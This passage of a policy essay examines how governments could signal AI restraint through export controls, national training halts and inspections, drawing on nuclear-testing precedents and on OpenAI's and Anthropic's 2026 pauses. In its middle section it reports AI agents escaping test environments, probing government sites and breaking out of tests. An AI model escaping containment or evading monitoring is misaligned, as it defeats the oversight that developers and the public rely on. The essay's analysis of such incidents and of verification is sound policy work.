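But China's October 2025 rules on rare-earth exports came ten days after Washington had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and both governments treated the rules as part of that dispute. The day after China announced them, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and American shares fell sharply. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths.

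China's rare earth controls worked well as coercion. Within three weeks Beijing had a concession it wanted, and the crisis was over. The threat was believable because a cut-off would hurt American industry far more than Chinese exporters, who earn relatively little from rare earths. But because China gives up so little in direct sales, the receiver can't infer much about Beijing's resolve from that loss. China loses more later, as customers find other suppliers, and this makes each use of the controls weaker than the last. On 20 October the United States and Australia signed a minerals agreement that they valued at $8.5 billion, and China will not get that business back by lifting its controls.

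If China cut off rare earths over AI, it would probably receive an offer of lower tariffs, as if this were another trade dispute. It could show otherwise by turning down a good trade offer and repeating that it wanted only a halt to automated research. Refusing would probably cost China more than the embargo and be much harder to explain as a commercial tactic.

The suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's headline on that meeting still called the truce "fragile". Either government could bring back its controls at short notice, so they remain usable as signals.

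### Halting the sender's own training

A government could pause its own most advanced AI work. It might order its companies not to train new leading models for 60 days, offer to extend the halt if the rival did the same, and say that training would otherwise resume.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. Publicly pledging to test models ties a government's hands, and building testing facilities is a sunk cost. Accounting for data centres' chip use year after year is an installment cost. Making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because later benefits can offset the extra expense. One case study describes something close to a halt. The report argues that Anthropic incurred an installment cost by holding back its first Claude model until another company had released a comparable product,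 which avoided adding to the rush that followed ChatGPT.

A national halt has features of several of these categories. Each week of lost progress is a sunk cost once it has passed, while future weeks are installments the sender can avoid by resuming development. If the rival also halts, the sender loses little ground relative to it. This resembles the refund in a reducible cost, except that it depends on the rival's actions, not the sender's.

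A state that halts its own AI development gives its rival little evidence that it would fight. The halt mainly supports the state's promise not to win the race while its rival pauses, so it would work better alongside a private threat than in place of one.

The best precedents between states come from nuclear testing. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of testing, and continued its own tests. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before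 resuming tests in February 1987. Kennedy made his offer alongside talks that both sides wanted to finish, but Reagan's government believed it needed to keep testing. An AI halt aimed at a government that believes it must keep training would probably meet the same response as Gorbachev's.

### What the company pauses showed

OpenAI's 2026 pauses are the best evidence of what such a halt would involve. On 18 August, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The work had "incurred great cost and delays", and the new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power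 as what it monitored.

Anthropic, the other leading company, did not join the pause. Four days earlier it had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign. But Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to check that their models are safe.

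The next pause came after an AI agent got out of its test environment on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and some other uses of its newest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had to be confident in its additional safeguards before resuming. OpenAI expected to pause again as AI developed. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, work had resumed by 1 October.

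Chinese media reported OpenAI's pause at once. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a state television report, described how OpenAI's monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes and how staff had ended the run two and a half hours later. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), from a Beijing business daily, reported that ChatGPT was running as usual and that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after its own models broke out of tests. Both articles correctly treated the pause as a response to accidents. OpenAI had not asked anything of China, and its decision to resume did not depend on what anyone else did.

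A government that ordered a halt would have to say plainly that the halt was a signal to its rival. Otherwise the rival would probably conclude that something had gone wrong in the sender's laboratories and see a chance to catch up. The American government did not even support the company's pause as an example to others. Asked about it, Trump said the United States was not "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China.

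Anthropic's experience shows how a promise to stop can fail. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected clear thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but often could not tell whether its own models had crossed them. It also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were probably beyond any single company. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

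Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that Anthropic would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many observers concluded that the company had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A government that promised to halt at some future threshold should expect similar doubts. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of willingness to stop because the company accepted the drawbacks immediately, though it set the length of each pause itself.

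The policy that replaced Anthropic's promise is closer to the offer a state would make. If Anthropic has a significant lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two governments could use a similar rule, but Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether the conditions apply.

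American companies might resist a halt less than they would have a year earlier. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to help monitor and coordinate the pace of development. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and a president would hear that argument against stopping first.

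### Whether a state that is behind can send this signal

The state that is behind is the most likely to be frightened, but it has less to offer by halting. If China is six months behind the United States and halts for two months while the United States carries on, China ends up eight months behind. The United States has no reason to match the halt, since China's programme was not in the lead.

Washington might also doubt that China had given anything up. Chinese laboratories are already short of computing power, so American officials could attribute a halt to a shortage of chips. They could also suspect that China planned to wait for the next American model and distil it, because the September advisory called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Beijing would see the halt as a serious sacrifice if it believed that small leads grow quickly, but Washington would have to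 know that Beijing believed this for the halt to be convincing.

China could make a more visible sacrifice in a field where it leads. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face because their makers give them away. If Beijing told those companies to stop releasing new models for three months, developers around the world would notice within weeks, and the companies would lose users to competitors. The most likely misreading is that the companies had decided to start charging for their models. To rule that out, Beijing could announce the reason beforehand, order its laboratories to keep people in charge of AI research during the pause, and offer to let inspectors check. Beijing would then be asking Washington to do only what China was already doing.

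A halt by the leading state is weaker evidence of its intentions, because that state risks less by stopping. If the United States had a six-month lead and stopped for two months, it would still be four months ahead. Like other sunk costs, the lost time would not show whether it meant to dominate its rivals later. A halt that used up the whole lead would be much harder to dismiss, but a president would find it very difficult to order.

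### How a rival would check

Without checks, a state could pretend to halt and lose nothing. The rival would have to worry about secret AI systems as well as known ones, as it would with a promise of restraint. However, it is easier to check that a computer is idle than that a model will never help with an attack.

OpenAI's pause shows why watching from outside is not enough to confirm a halt. ChatGPT kept serving users while the company's newest models were not training. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model repeatedly, as serving customers does, so a foreign agency measuring a data centre's electricity use or heat could easily miss the difference. A government that wanted a halt to be visible could shut down an entire training site, and satellites would detect the loss of heat. The rival would still have to worry about other sites, but it would know that the sender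 had given up something large.

Checking the remaining sites would require people inside them. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders in. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards on site. The protocols provide for a secure place to work, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes. These assessors do not work for a foreign government, and Beijing would want inspectors of its own or from a country it trusts. Interviews with staff might be the best protection against a hidden training run, since a company would struggle to hide one from the researchers it needed to run it.

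CSET warns that being open in order to send a signal conflicts with security. An inspector who can confirm that a cluster is idle may also learn how the company builds its models. Devices built into the chips might one day report what the chips are doing without revealing more, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is a more encouraging precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The group's scientists were recording there by July, about two months after signing the agreement and almost a year after the halt began. The monitoring did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, but it showed that Moscow would let Americans check its compliance on Soviet territory.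 A 60-day AI halt could end before the two governments had agreed on which inspectors could enter which buildings. The state sending the signal would do better to settle the inspectors' names and access first, and announce the halt when they were ready to travel.
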